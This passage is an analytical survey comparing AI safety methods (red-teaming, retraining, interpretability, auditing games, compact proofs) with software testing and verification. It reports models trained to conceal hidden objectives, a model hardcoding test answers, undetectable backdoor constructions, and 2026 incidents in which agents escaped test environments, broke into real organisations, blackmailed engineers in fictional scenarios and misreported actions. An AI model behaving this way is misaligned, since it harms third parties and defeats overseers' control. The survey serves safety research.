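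Chen and colleagues then tested whether the repairs worked beyond those benchmarks. For each failure, they had held out another benchmark that the agents never saw. For example, the agents worked on prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model is processing) using ordinary text tasks, and the hidden benchmark tested an agent with tools. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In audits where another model invented new scenarios and held conversations of up to five turns, the repaired models did better on almost every failure and conversation length.

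"Mitigate" in the title means reduce. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. The check on general ability was also weak. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten repaired models, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. These models passed anyway because the check can't reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. A software reviewer would be unlikely to accept a patch that left most of the problem in place and was tested this weakly for side effects.

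The agents also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. A monitor caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of these became a reported result.

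The study's most important limit is that every failure was common and already had benchmarks. The researchers chose models with plenty of room to improve on each one. An agent has nothing to work towards if a failure is unknown or so rare that tests almost never show it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that on research tasks whose results are hard to judge, automated work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether their repairs last through extensive further training.

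The approach was also tried on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only some of its safety training. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for it. The best dataset, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model's alignment score to 65%, against 72% for the released version. The 65% may be too high, because the dataset was chosen using the same audit that produced the score. All ten failures had to be treated together, because reducing one can make another worse.

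### Whether a repair can reach further than a patch

A software patch fixes the code it changes and nothing else. Qi and colleagues describe a Linux vulnerability in which three functions in one file sent out memory without clearing it first, and each needed its own added line. Likewise, the fix for Heartbleed did not fix the similar mistake in lean-zip's parser.

Retraining can also reduce failures it didn't target. Training Claude on advice about users' ethical dilemmas made it less likely to blackmail engineers, and Chen and colleagues' repairs worked on benchmarks that the agents had not encountered. In a conventional program, fixing one buffer over-read leaves the others in place, including any that nobody has found. The argument that AI isn't software tends to overlook this advantage of networks.

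The drawback of retraining is that nobody can tell how far the repair extends by inspecting it. A short proof shows that the line added to the copying function covers every oversized message, but developers have to measure the effect of retraining with more tests, and the rule of three limits what those tests can show about rare failures.

The usefulness of a single red-team finding depends on what developers do with it. Suppose a red-teamer discovers that an assistant will explain how to poison someone if the request is presented as a scene in a play. Developers could block that exact prompt, but this would achieve very little beyond fixing that one case, because an attacker could rewrite the scene.

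Developers could instead add the prompt, with a good answer, to the training data. One more example probably won't do much, since Claude improved little after training on thousands of near-copies whose answers gave no reasons. Variety also matters, because when Chen and colleagues' agents optimised a single benchmark, the result didn't generalise. The prompt is more useful as part of a varied collection, and more useful still if the answer explains why the assistant refuses.

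A found failure is most useful as evidence about a class of behaviour. The red-teamer could try song lyrics, letters and other crimes to see how far the failure extends. If the assistant fails on all of these, its safety training may contain too few examples involving fiction, much as Claude 4's contained too few involving tools. Correcting that could prevent failures that nobody has found. However, it's hard to tell which failures belong to the same class. Anthropic has largely fixed the behaviour in its original blackmail tests, but has since described agents in other simulated settings that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. In software, two crashes count as the same bug if one patch removes both. Without such a patch, it's hard to say whether these failures come from new faults or the old one.

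Training on a finding also makes it less useful as a test, because the model may learn to handle that case and little else. Developers have to decide which findings to train on and which to hold back, as Chen and colleagues did with their hidden benchmarks. The programmer who fixed the copying function, by contrast, could use the same message to find the fault and to check the repair.

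## Interpretability as code audit

Mechanistic interpretability tries to make networks readable so that developers don't have to rely on tests alone. In practice, the research is much closer to a code audit than to formal verification, its usual counterpart in the software analogy.

### Four steps on one sentence

A code auditor, whether a person or a language model, reads part of a program, forms a hypothesis, and runs the program to check it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process for reverse engineering a neural network, in which researchers break the network into components, describe each one, work out how they interact, and check the result by experiment.

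*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might have worked this out in two steps or memorised a similar sentence.

1. Choose a part. The researchers look at which internal features are active while the model processes the sentence. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to something a person can name, such as Texas.
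2. Form a hypothesis. The connections between features suggest that "Dallas" activates "Texas", and that "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin".
3. Intervene. When the researchers suppress the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weaken, but the features for naming a capital hardly change. The model now names other states' capitals.
4. Confirm. They replace the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they found using a similar sentence about Oakland. The model answers "Sacramento".

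Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model does reason in two steps here, but also uses a memorised shortcut. They labelled the features before measuring the effects of the interventions, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

This is good evidence of the kind an audit provides. A proof would cover every input in a stated set, such as all sentences of this form that name an American city. The experiment doesn't rule out that the model takes a different route for some other city and gets the answer wrong.

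A code audit has two advantages that the Dallas experiment lacks. First, source code has a defined meaning. The C language definition establishes what the line that copies *L* bytes does, and the line does the same thing for every message. Second, the source is the whole program. If the compiler works correctly, the running program does nothing that the source doesn't specify. Interpretability researchers have to construct what they read, and it leaves out part of the network.

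### Features and the error term

Neurons are the obvious components of a network to read, but most of them respond to many unrelated things. Researchers attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It rewrites a list of activations *x* as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

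*x* = *a*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + ε

Each *d* is a feature's direction, the pattern it makes across the neurons, and each *a* is how strongly the feature is active. The last term, ε, is whatever the features don't reproduce.

Suppose two neurons have the values 3 and 2, and the dictionary contains three features with the directions (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The autoencoder might set the first feature to 2, the second to 0.9 and the third to zero. The weighted directions add up to (2.9, 2), so the error is (0.1, 0). The three features share two neurons, and the description is short because only two of the features are active.

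Training penalises both error and feature activity. Raising the penalty on activity produces a shorter description with a larger error. Researchers could eliminate the error by keeping the original neurons, but they can't interpret those.

Dictionaries also seem far from complete. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

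People usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, and the names can be wrong. While studying how a model adds, Ameisen and colleagues found that a feature which seemed to represent sums ending in 5 actually responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. They could correct the mistake because they had mapped the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can list every request that a model might refuse, so a mistake about a "refusal" feature would be much harder to notice.

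### What an attribution graph leaves out

An autoencoder describes activations at one point in a network. To show how features affect each other, Ameisen and colleagues train a related tool called a cross-layer transcoder. Its features predict the outputs of the layers that process each word separately. The researchers can then replace those layers with the transcoder and run the resulting model, which they call a replacement model.

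The best replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next word fragment as the original in 50% of cases. This test was harder than ordinary text because it included only fragments that the original had predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Still, a code auditor would not expect a program's behavior to differ from its source code this often.

For any single prompt, the researchers can make the outputs match the original model's exactly. They measure the error at every point, add it back, and copy the original model's attention patterns (which determine what earlier text the model draws on at each word). The attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected model. It contains the words of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs, with arrows showing how much each adds to the next. The exact match doesn't show that the explanation is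 complete, because the researchers added the errors back to produce it. An error node sends arrows to later features but has none coming in, and nobody knows what it represents.

The errors are substantial. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5% for the research model, with an average of 88 features active per word fragment. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 features active. These percentages don't measure how much of the model's behaviour remains unexplained, because an error's effect on the answer may not match its size.

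Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs provided "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the failures matter for safety. In one case, a user asked for malware in scrambled capital letters and the model refused. The researchers couldn't trace why, because almost everything in the graph above the scrambled words was an error node. Attempts to get past a model's safety training often look unusual, while a transcoder learns mostly from ordinary text.

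Holding the attention patterns fixed caused another failure. Asked to pick the year World War II ended, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that the model had used the letter B, but not how it had recognised 1945 as correct. A later extension of the method also traces attention, which should fill some of these gaps.

Gaps in what a transcoder captures make a null result hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found that a language model sometimes plans a rhyme before it starts writing the line, but they found features for the planned word in only about half the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model didn't plan or the transcoder had no feature for the word.

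Confirming a finding, the last step of an audit, is also less certain than in software. An auditor who suspects a buffer over-read can run the program under AddressSanitizer and get an answer that is almost always right. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried suppressing a whole group of features at several layers, chose the layer with the largest effect, and checked whether the model changed in the expected direction. Their predictions were fairly good for effects a few layers later but much worse further on, because small discrepancies built up.

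If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could in principle run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. A commenter suggests this in response to *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a 2025 post by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. The idea is sound, but the replacement model shows that it is still far off. Another commenter says that explanations so far have accounted for at most about 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model they were meant to explain. Nanda adds that features may carry more information than their names describe, so a part that people think they understand could still contain something harmful.

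### Audits with a planted fault

Researchers can tell how much an audit missed only if someone knows what is inside the model. They therefore run auditing games, in which one group hides a fault in a model and others try to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Amodei describes an auditing game at Anthropic in which several teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

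That is encouraging, but a handful of teams is too few to show whether the tools made the difference, and people can't repeat a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent that starts afresh each time, and had it investigate many models.

The researchers started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. One copy subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which gave 56 models. An agent built from Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and succeeded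 if any guess was right. It did this 16 times for each model with each set of tools.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using only ordinary chat. The table shows the average change in its success rate when it also had one of five tools that read or alter the model's internals.

| How the behaviour got in | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating answers that reveal nothing | 6.7 points higher |
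| Example conversations | Imitating answers that reveal nothing | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Also learning from confessions as bad examples | 3.5 points lower |
| Example conversations | Also learning from confessions as bad examples | 3.8 points lower |

The most successful tools didn't read the models' internals. One has the model continue raw text, without the usual chat format, from many different openings supplied by a second model. The agent succeeded 58.0% of the time with this tool. Most of the tool's advantage came from the models trained on documents, which may have been easy to catch because continuing a document resembles their training. On the hardest group, trained on conversations with confessions used as examples of what not to do, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

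Reading the internals sometimes helped a great deal. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent found this in only 1 of 16 attempts using chat. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But two of the tools that only vary the prompts succeeded in 15.

The agent didn't always make good use of what it found. Another model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers to the tests. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. A more capable investigator might have followed up on it, so these results may underestimate how useful the tools are.

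The benchmark may also make auditing look too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves traces that are unusually easy to find, and a fault that developed gradually during training might leave no such traces. Every model in the benchmark also has a planted behaviour, and the agent always makes ten guesses, so the results don't show whether an audit could correctly clear a model with no hidden behaviour.

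The table gives little support to the idea that reading models' internals will become more valuable as companies train their models harder to appear friendly. Some people expect this because such training acts mainly on what a model says. Their expectation is plausible, but under the stronger training against confession, the tools for reading internals were less useful than chat alone. However, Sheshadri and colleagues cite a separate game in which investigators who could only query the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

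### Turning an explanation into a proof

An auditor's understanding of a program can help prove things about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this with neural networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each transformer has one attention layer, and their average accuracy is 99.92%.

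The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64<sup>4</sup> sequences, or about 17 million. This needs no understanding of how the network works, but it soon becomes impossible as sequences get longer. Sequences of ten numbers instead of four would number about 10<sup>18</sup>.

Gross and colleagues found that the networks give larger numbers more attention and then copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number gets by about 3.4. If the numbers are 60, 59, 59 and 3, the 60 gets about 63% of the attention and the two 59s share nearly all the rest.

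This explanation makes shorter proofs possible. Because of the way attention averages its inputs, a network that gets certain simpler sequences right, such as 60, 12, 12, 7 and 60, 31, 31, 7, must also get 60, 12, 31, 7 right. The simpler sequences have the same largest number and the same last number, and at most one other value. Each of them helps settle many other sequences, so the proof has far fewer cases to check. A still shorter proof uses the fact that small numbers get little attention. It groups them together and assumes that the input always contains the most harmful one.

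| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder treatment of errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less calculation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third is even shorter, but its guarantee is much weaker because it has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. The networks themselves are just as accurate as before.

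The last two rows differ because of a trick that shows how this pessimism works. Suppose two parts of a network, A and B, both add to the correct answer's lead over its rivals. For even numbers, A adds 0 and B adds between 9 and 11. For odd numbers, A adds 10 and B adds between −1 and 1. The lead is always at least 9. But a proof that bounds A and B separately must add their worst cases, 0 and −1, even though they never occur together. It can guarantee only a lead of −1, so it can't rule out a wrong answer. If the proof instead counts B's average for each case (10 for even numbers, 0 for odd) as part of A, then A always adds 10 and B subtracts at most 1, so the proof guarantees the full lead of 9.

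This trick works when somebody knows how the errors relate to each other, but Gross and colleagues found that often nobody does. In the one-layer network they studied, the table of how much attention each number gets is the product of several smaller tables, and one simple pattern accounts for nearly all of the full table. When they simplified each smaller table separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that many larger networks have no short explanation of why the errors don't build up.

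The GPT-2 certificates in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* involve a much larger network, but they don't guarantee how often it gives a good answer. The max-of-four result is a proof about overall performance across all inputs, and no comparable proof yet exists for a network close to the size of a useful language model. Such a proof would also need a specification, which would be harder to write than "return the largest number."

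### Arguments that presume independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, has proposed a weaker standard, the heuristic argument. Someone making a heuristic argument assumes that quantities are unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise, then revises the estimate. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the approach in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), and Gross and colleagues suggest it as a possible way around their problem with errors.

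Suppose an explanation leaves 10,000 small errors, each of which raises or lowers the correct answer's lead by 0.001. If the lead is 1, a proof has to cover the case where every error lowers it. The errors would then subtract 10, so the proof cannot guarantee that the answer is right. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, they will mostly cancel, and their total will typically be around 0.1. This gives a heuristic argument that the answer is almost certainly right.

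Engineers and scientists usually reason about noise this way, and the approach might work in networks far too large for proof. Wu and Hilton made an early attempt at this with activation extrapolation, which they tested on very small models.

The drawback is that a heuristic argument can be wrong even when its reasoning contains no mistake, because some errors may be related in a way nobody noticed. In ordinary use this may be an acceptable risk. But somebody trying to defeat the argument will look for inputs on which the errors reinforce each other, or build a network that has such inputs.

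### Backdoors that no reader can find

A malicious trainer can hide a backdoor in a network in a way that provably defeats some kinds of inspection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company secretly adds a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, perhaps to the last few digits of the requested amount. It then sells this service to applicants.

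One version of the backdoor uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the key. The company builds a signature checker into the network. If the small details of an application contain a valid signature, the network changes its decision. The bank could test the network for years without finding an input on which it differs from one without the backdoor, because that would mean forging a signature. But somebody reading the weights might notice the checker, as an auditor reading source code would, which makes this kind of backdoor a strong argument for looking inside the network.

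Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor designed to escape detection even when someone inspects the weights. Training normally begins with random numbers. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data, but chooses starting numbers that look random and hide a pattern. The bank can examine every weight, all the data and the starting numbers, and still can't tell in any feasible amount of time whether the network has a backdoor. An efficient way to tell could also be used to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

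The result depends on that belief, which is standard in cryptography but unproved. It also requires a malicious trainer and covers only specific training methods, including random Fourier features and a related method for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other popular methods, so it doesn't establish that anyone can hide such a backdoor in a large language model. It also doesn't imply that accidental faults are hard to find.

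But if the assumptions hold, no efficient way of reading networks, however advanced, can detect every backdoor. A buyer who doesn't trust the trainer needs other protection. The buyer could supply the random starting numbers and require proof that the trainer used them, or add noise to each input to disrupt the small changes that trigger the backdoor. Training the network some more isn't a dependable remedy, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that signature backdoors can survive it.

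Attackers who only tamper with training data have less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors in which the attacker's secret rule reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. The attack fails if the rule is too hard to learn from those examples. If the model can learn it, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training. The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest part, and Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing a backdoor rather than discovering that one exists.

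### How much to expect from reading

Amodei argues for interpretability mainly as a way to detect deception. He says that testing a model for deceit by watching its behaviour is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be of some use, but a deceptive model controls the behaviour being observed. He wants something like an MRI scan that would very probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers could scan a model, treat the problems they found and scan it again. In 2025 he announced that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years.

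Nanda used to hold a similar view. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* he accepts that behaviour can mislead, but thinks people judge testing by a standard they don't apply to interpretability. Tools for reading networks miss features, researchers have no known answers to check their explanations against, and a capable model might learn to hide its reasoning from the tools. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it isn't. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, summarises him as saying that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

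The two disagree less than this suggests. Nanda's pessimism is about very high reliability with systems much more intelligent than people, which he doesn't expect testing to achieve either. He also allows that large numbers of AI researchers might find methods nobody has thought of. Meanwhile, he recommends interpretability as one layer of defence among several. For instance, a lightweight check on a model's activations could run all the time and trigger a more intensive review when it raises an alarm.

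How much a layer adds depends on whether it catches what the others miss. Suppose testing finds 90% of dangerous models and reading the internals finds 50%. If the two methods fail independently, together they miss 5% instead of 10%, which is a worthwhile gain. If reading the internals finds only models that testing also finds, together they still miss 10%. AuditBench gives some reason to worry that the two methods overlap in this way. Tools that varied the prompts also exposed the bias against AI regulation, more often than the autoencoder did, and they were the only kind of tool that helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's staff.

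## What the record implies for red-teaming and for understanding

If testing models and reading their internals catch mostly the same dangerous ones, a funder who has to choose should start with the cheaper method. Many people would rather base the choice on the record of software verification, but they cite different parts of it. Some point out that fuzzing outperformed proof in practice, and others that searches found no bugs inside proved code. A newer argument dates from 2026, when language models that read code found faults that years of fuzzing had missed.

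### Red-teaming first, because fuzzing outperformed proof

The premise about software is mostly true. Fuzzers found tens of thousands of bugs in programs that would have taken too much work to prove correct, though the best test generators now also use solvers. Fuzzers could do this because running a test and noticing a failure both took almost no effort. The argument applies to AI only to the extent that both are also easy there.

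A language model can write thousands of prompts overnight, so the comparison with fuzzing is fair for a chatbot that only produces text. Tests of agents take longer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, mostly long attempts by Claude models to solve hacking exercises. The fuzzers that tested lean-zip ran it about 1,500 times a second, so they would have reached that number of runs in a minute and a half.

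Unlike a program crash under a fuzzer, a failed test of an agent can also do damage. In six of Anthropic's runs, agents given the task of attacking a simulated target broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other and left the test machines connected to the internet.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, had a similar experience in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and one agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access to make the test realistic. It now wants testers to justify such access each time. That makes testing safer but less realistic, and models already recognise many tests. People who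 fuzz ordinary programs rarely have to trade realism for safety.

Noticing failures was harder still. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but nobody noticed it for about three months. About one test run in 23,500 had produced the kind of failure that red-teamers look for, but Anthropic had no oracle to detect it. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic then knew what to look for, started its review on 23 July, and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

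It was therefore easy to recognize a model reaching the internet from an environment that should have been sealed, once somebody had named that event. This suggests a better version of the argument, in which red-teaming comes first for failures that software can observe, and testers write down the rules before they start. Beyer and Lemberger's figures show how much a stated target can help. The test generator Klee found 541 bugs in 679 programs when it was set to reach the error in each one, but the tests it generated to exercise every branch of the same programs found only 285.

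Even this version doesn't extend to clean results. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests Astra never tried to exceed its authorised scope, compared with a rate of 48% for an earlier model, Sol, without safeguards. But according to the newsletter Transformer, which argues that OpenAI should not have released the model, Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated. When AISI put it in an environment like those behind the summer's incidents, it wrote malicious code and attempted social engineering. One such run is enough to show that the behaviour is possible, however many good runs OpenAI's tests produce.

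The fuzzing record supports starting with red-teaming when failures are observable and not too rare. Red-teaming supplies the examples that developers need for retraining, and no other method has supplied nearly as many. But the record doesn't support treating a model as safe because the red team found nothing.

### Understanding first, because nobody found bugs in proved code

The evidence here is good but narrow. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in three verified protocols, and Csmith found none in CompCert's verified passes. Such guarantees cover only what was checked. Carlini and colleagues give a recent example involving a weaker guarantee, memory safety. They used Mythos Preview to examine a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' virtual computers apart. It was written in a memory-safe language, which automatically prevents most memory faults but lets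 programmers turn off the protection for parts of the code. Programs that deal directly with hardware must do this, and Mythos Preview found an out-of-bounds write in one of the unprotected parts.

The argument is weakest where it moves from proof to understanding. GCC's developers understand their compiler, just as CompCert's developers understand theirs, yet Csmith found hundreds of bugs in GCC and LLVM. CompCert did better because its developers had also written a proof. Likewise, programmers could read and explain FFmpeg's video decoder, but they missed a vulnerability in it for 16 years.

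Programmers who understood their software but hadn't proved it correct still missed many bugs. The record gives no reason to expect better results from understanding a neural network. The results may be worse, because researchers' explanations of networks include an error term that nobody can interpret and usually cover only a few chosen prompts.

Understanding a network can help researchers prove things about it. Gross and colleagues used an explanation of a tiny network to guarantee 95.3% accuracy at picking the largest of four numbers. This approach may one day work for larger networks, but for language models, researchers have neither a method that scales nor a postcondition that captures harm. Funding the research as a long shot could be reasonable, but CompCert's success doesn't make it more likely to succeed.

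A more practical version is to prove properties of the software around the network rather than of the network itself. Containers, gateways and package servers are ordinary programs, so the record of software verification applies to them directly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got out through a previously unknown vulnerability in a server that supplied software packages to the test machines. "No traffic from a test machine reaches the internet" is a good postcondition, and a small gateway proven to enforce it might have kept the agents in.

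Such a proof would assume that people had configured the gateway correctly. In Anthropic's incidents the path to the internet was open by mistake, and at AISI the testers had opened it deliberately, so a gateway with such a proof could have worked perfectly in both places and made no difference.

### Reading networks, because reading code found what fuzzers missed

Carlini and colleagues also tested Mythos Preview on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz. They ran it once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data enters a program. It caused 595 crashes in the two mildest of five categories, and in ten cases it took full control of a fully patched program. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, never took full control. Years of fuzzing had already removed the bugs that are easy to find that way, so the test doesn't show whether fuzzing or reading code works better, but it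 leaves little doubt that reading code finds bugs that fuzzing misses.

A bug that went unnoticed for 27 years in the operating system OpenBSD illustrates what this kind of reading depends on. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which bytes have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of "holes", the ranges still missing. Suppose the sender has sent bytes 1 to 20, and only bytes 11 to 14 are missing. The program deletes that hole if a new report covers it, which requires the report to start at 11 or below. It adds a new hole if the report starts above 20. No number is both at most 11 and above 20, so it looks as if one report can never make the program both delete the hole and add a new one.

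But OpenBSD compared two of these numbers by subtracting them and checking whether the result was negative. The real numbers have 32 bits, but the fault works the same way with 8 bits, where any difference from 128 to 255 counts as negative. Suppose an attacker sends a report that starts at 140.

1. 140 − 11 is 129, which a signed byte stores as −127. The program concludes that 140 is below 11.
2. 140 − 20 is 120, which is positive. The program concludes that 140 is above 20.
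3. The program deletes its only hole, tries to attach a new one to a list that is now empty, and crashes.

Every step follows from exact rules about how computers subtract and store numbers. Someone who knows the rules can predict the crash from the code alone, then confirm it by sending the report to the machine.

Nobody has such rules for the features inside a network. When researchers label a feature "deception", they are summarising the texts that activate it most, and nobody can deduce from the label that the model will lie to a particular customer about a refund. Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning. Models can practise both on vast amounts of code whose behaviour anyone can check, but there is no comparable collection of networks with correctly labelled parts.

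Confirmation is also less automatic than the argument assumes, even for programs. The model checker PeSCo found 667 bugs in Beyer and Lemberger's comparison, but running the program confirmed only 475 of them, probably because some of its reports left out the input values needed for a working test. Interpretability researchers often have the same problem. They may find a worrying feature without knowing which prompts would make it matter, and once they have a prompt, they still need an oracle to judge the answer.

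The argument is stronger if the automated reader examines material that already has a meaning, such as transcripts, records of tool calls and the model's written reasoning.

This kind of reading produced findings in 2026. AISI combined automated scanning of its transcripts with manual analysis by experts. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of earlier runs, and hindsight helped it recognise similar behaviour. The approach relies on models writing down what they are doing in a form people can follow, and The Next Web reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor.

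That argument supports reading logs, but it supports interpretability only indirectly. The auditor's routine of forming a hypothesis and running the system to check it also applies to internals. Language models may make it practical to repeat this for thousands of features, although the agents in AuditBench gained little from tools that read internals.

### How AI failures came to light in 2025 and 2026

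There is also direct evidence about which methods find failures in AI systems. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 come from METR's own capability tests. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead without asking permission.

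The table shows how these failures and several others came to light.

| Failure | How people found out | Type of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 models blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios (2025) | Anthropic tested the models in those scenarios | Deliberate test |
| Agents cheated or overstepped in METR's capability tests (18 selected cases) | METR reviewed the runs | Log review |
| Claude models broke into three organisations' systems (from April 2026) | Anthropic reviewed its runs after OpenAI's disclosure | Log review |
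| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (July 2026) | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, and OpenAI later traced it to its own agents | Outside victim, then live monitoring |
| Agents acted against real people and organisations in AISI's tests (July 2026) | AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic | Live monitoring |
| GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its actions and exceeded its authorisation (September 2026) | OpenAI ran alignment tests before release | Pre-release test |

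None of the published accounts credits the discovery to a reading of the model's internals.

Monitoring performed worse in the Hugging Face case than the table suggests. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert drew OpenAI's attention to agents misbehaving inside its systems, and on 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and linked the agents to the break-in.

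An earlier alert, on 27 June, led OpenAI's responders to a test in which agents were using the package server to pass messages, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Another alert, on 5 July, showed that agents had taken over the server. OpenAI took it offline and made some repairs, then resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, the day before the agents found another way out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The alerts worked, but people misjudged what they meant, and neither more red-teaming nor better interpretability would necessarily have corrected that.

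Funding shouldn't go to whichever method has the most entries in the table, because companies choose what to publish. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch. Of the 24 cases in METR's catalogue that come from public documents, 21 are from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its models, but this may only be because Anthropic publishes more detail. On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* added six reports covering behaviour from the previous six months.

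METR's catalogue also leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so it can't measure how much red-teaming finds. And the discoveries aren't independent. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its logs, and AISI is now checking its past tests for similar behaviour.

Outside reviews have limits too. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to analyse the Hugging Face incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that they looked only at events from 7 to 13 July. Their analysis therefore did not cover the warnings of May and June.

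Such a table is more likely to include conspicuous failures. A break-in leaves network traffic and sometimes a victim who complains, but an assistant that subtly slants its advice leaves neither. Victims don't always notice even a break-in. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations that Claude had broken into, and neither had noticed.

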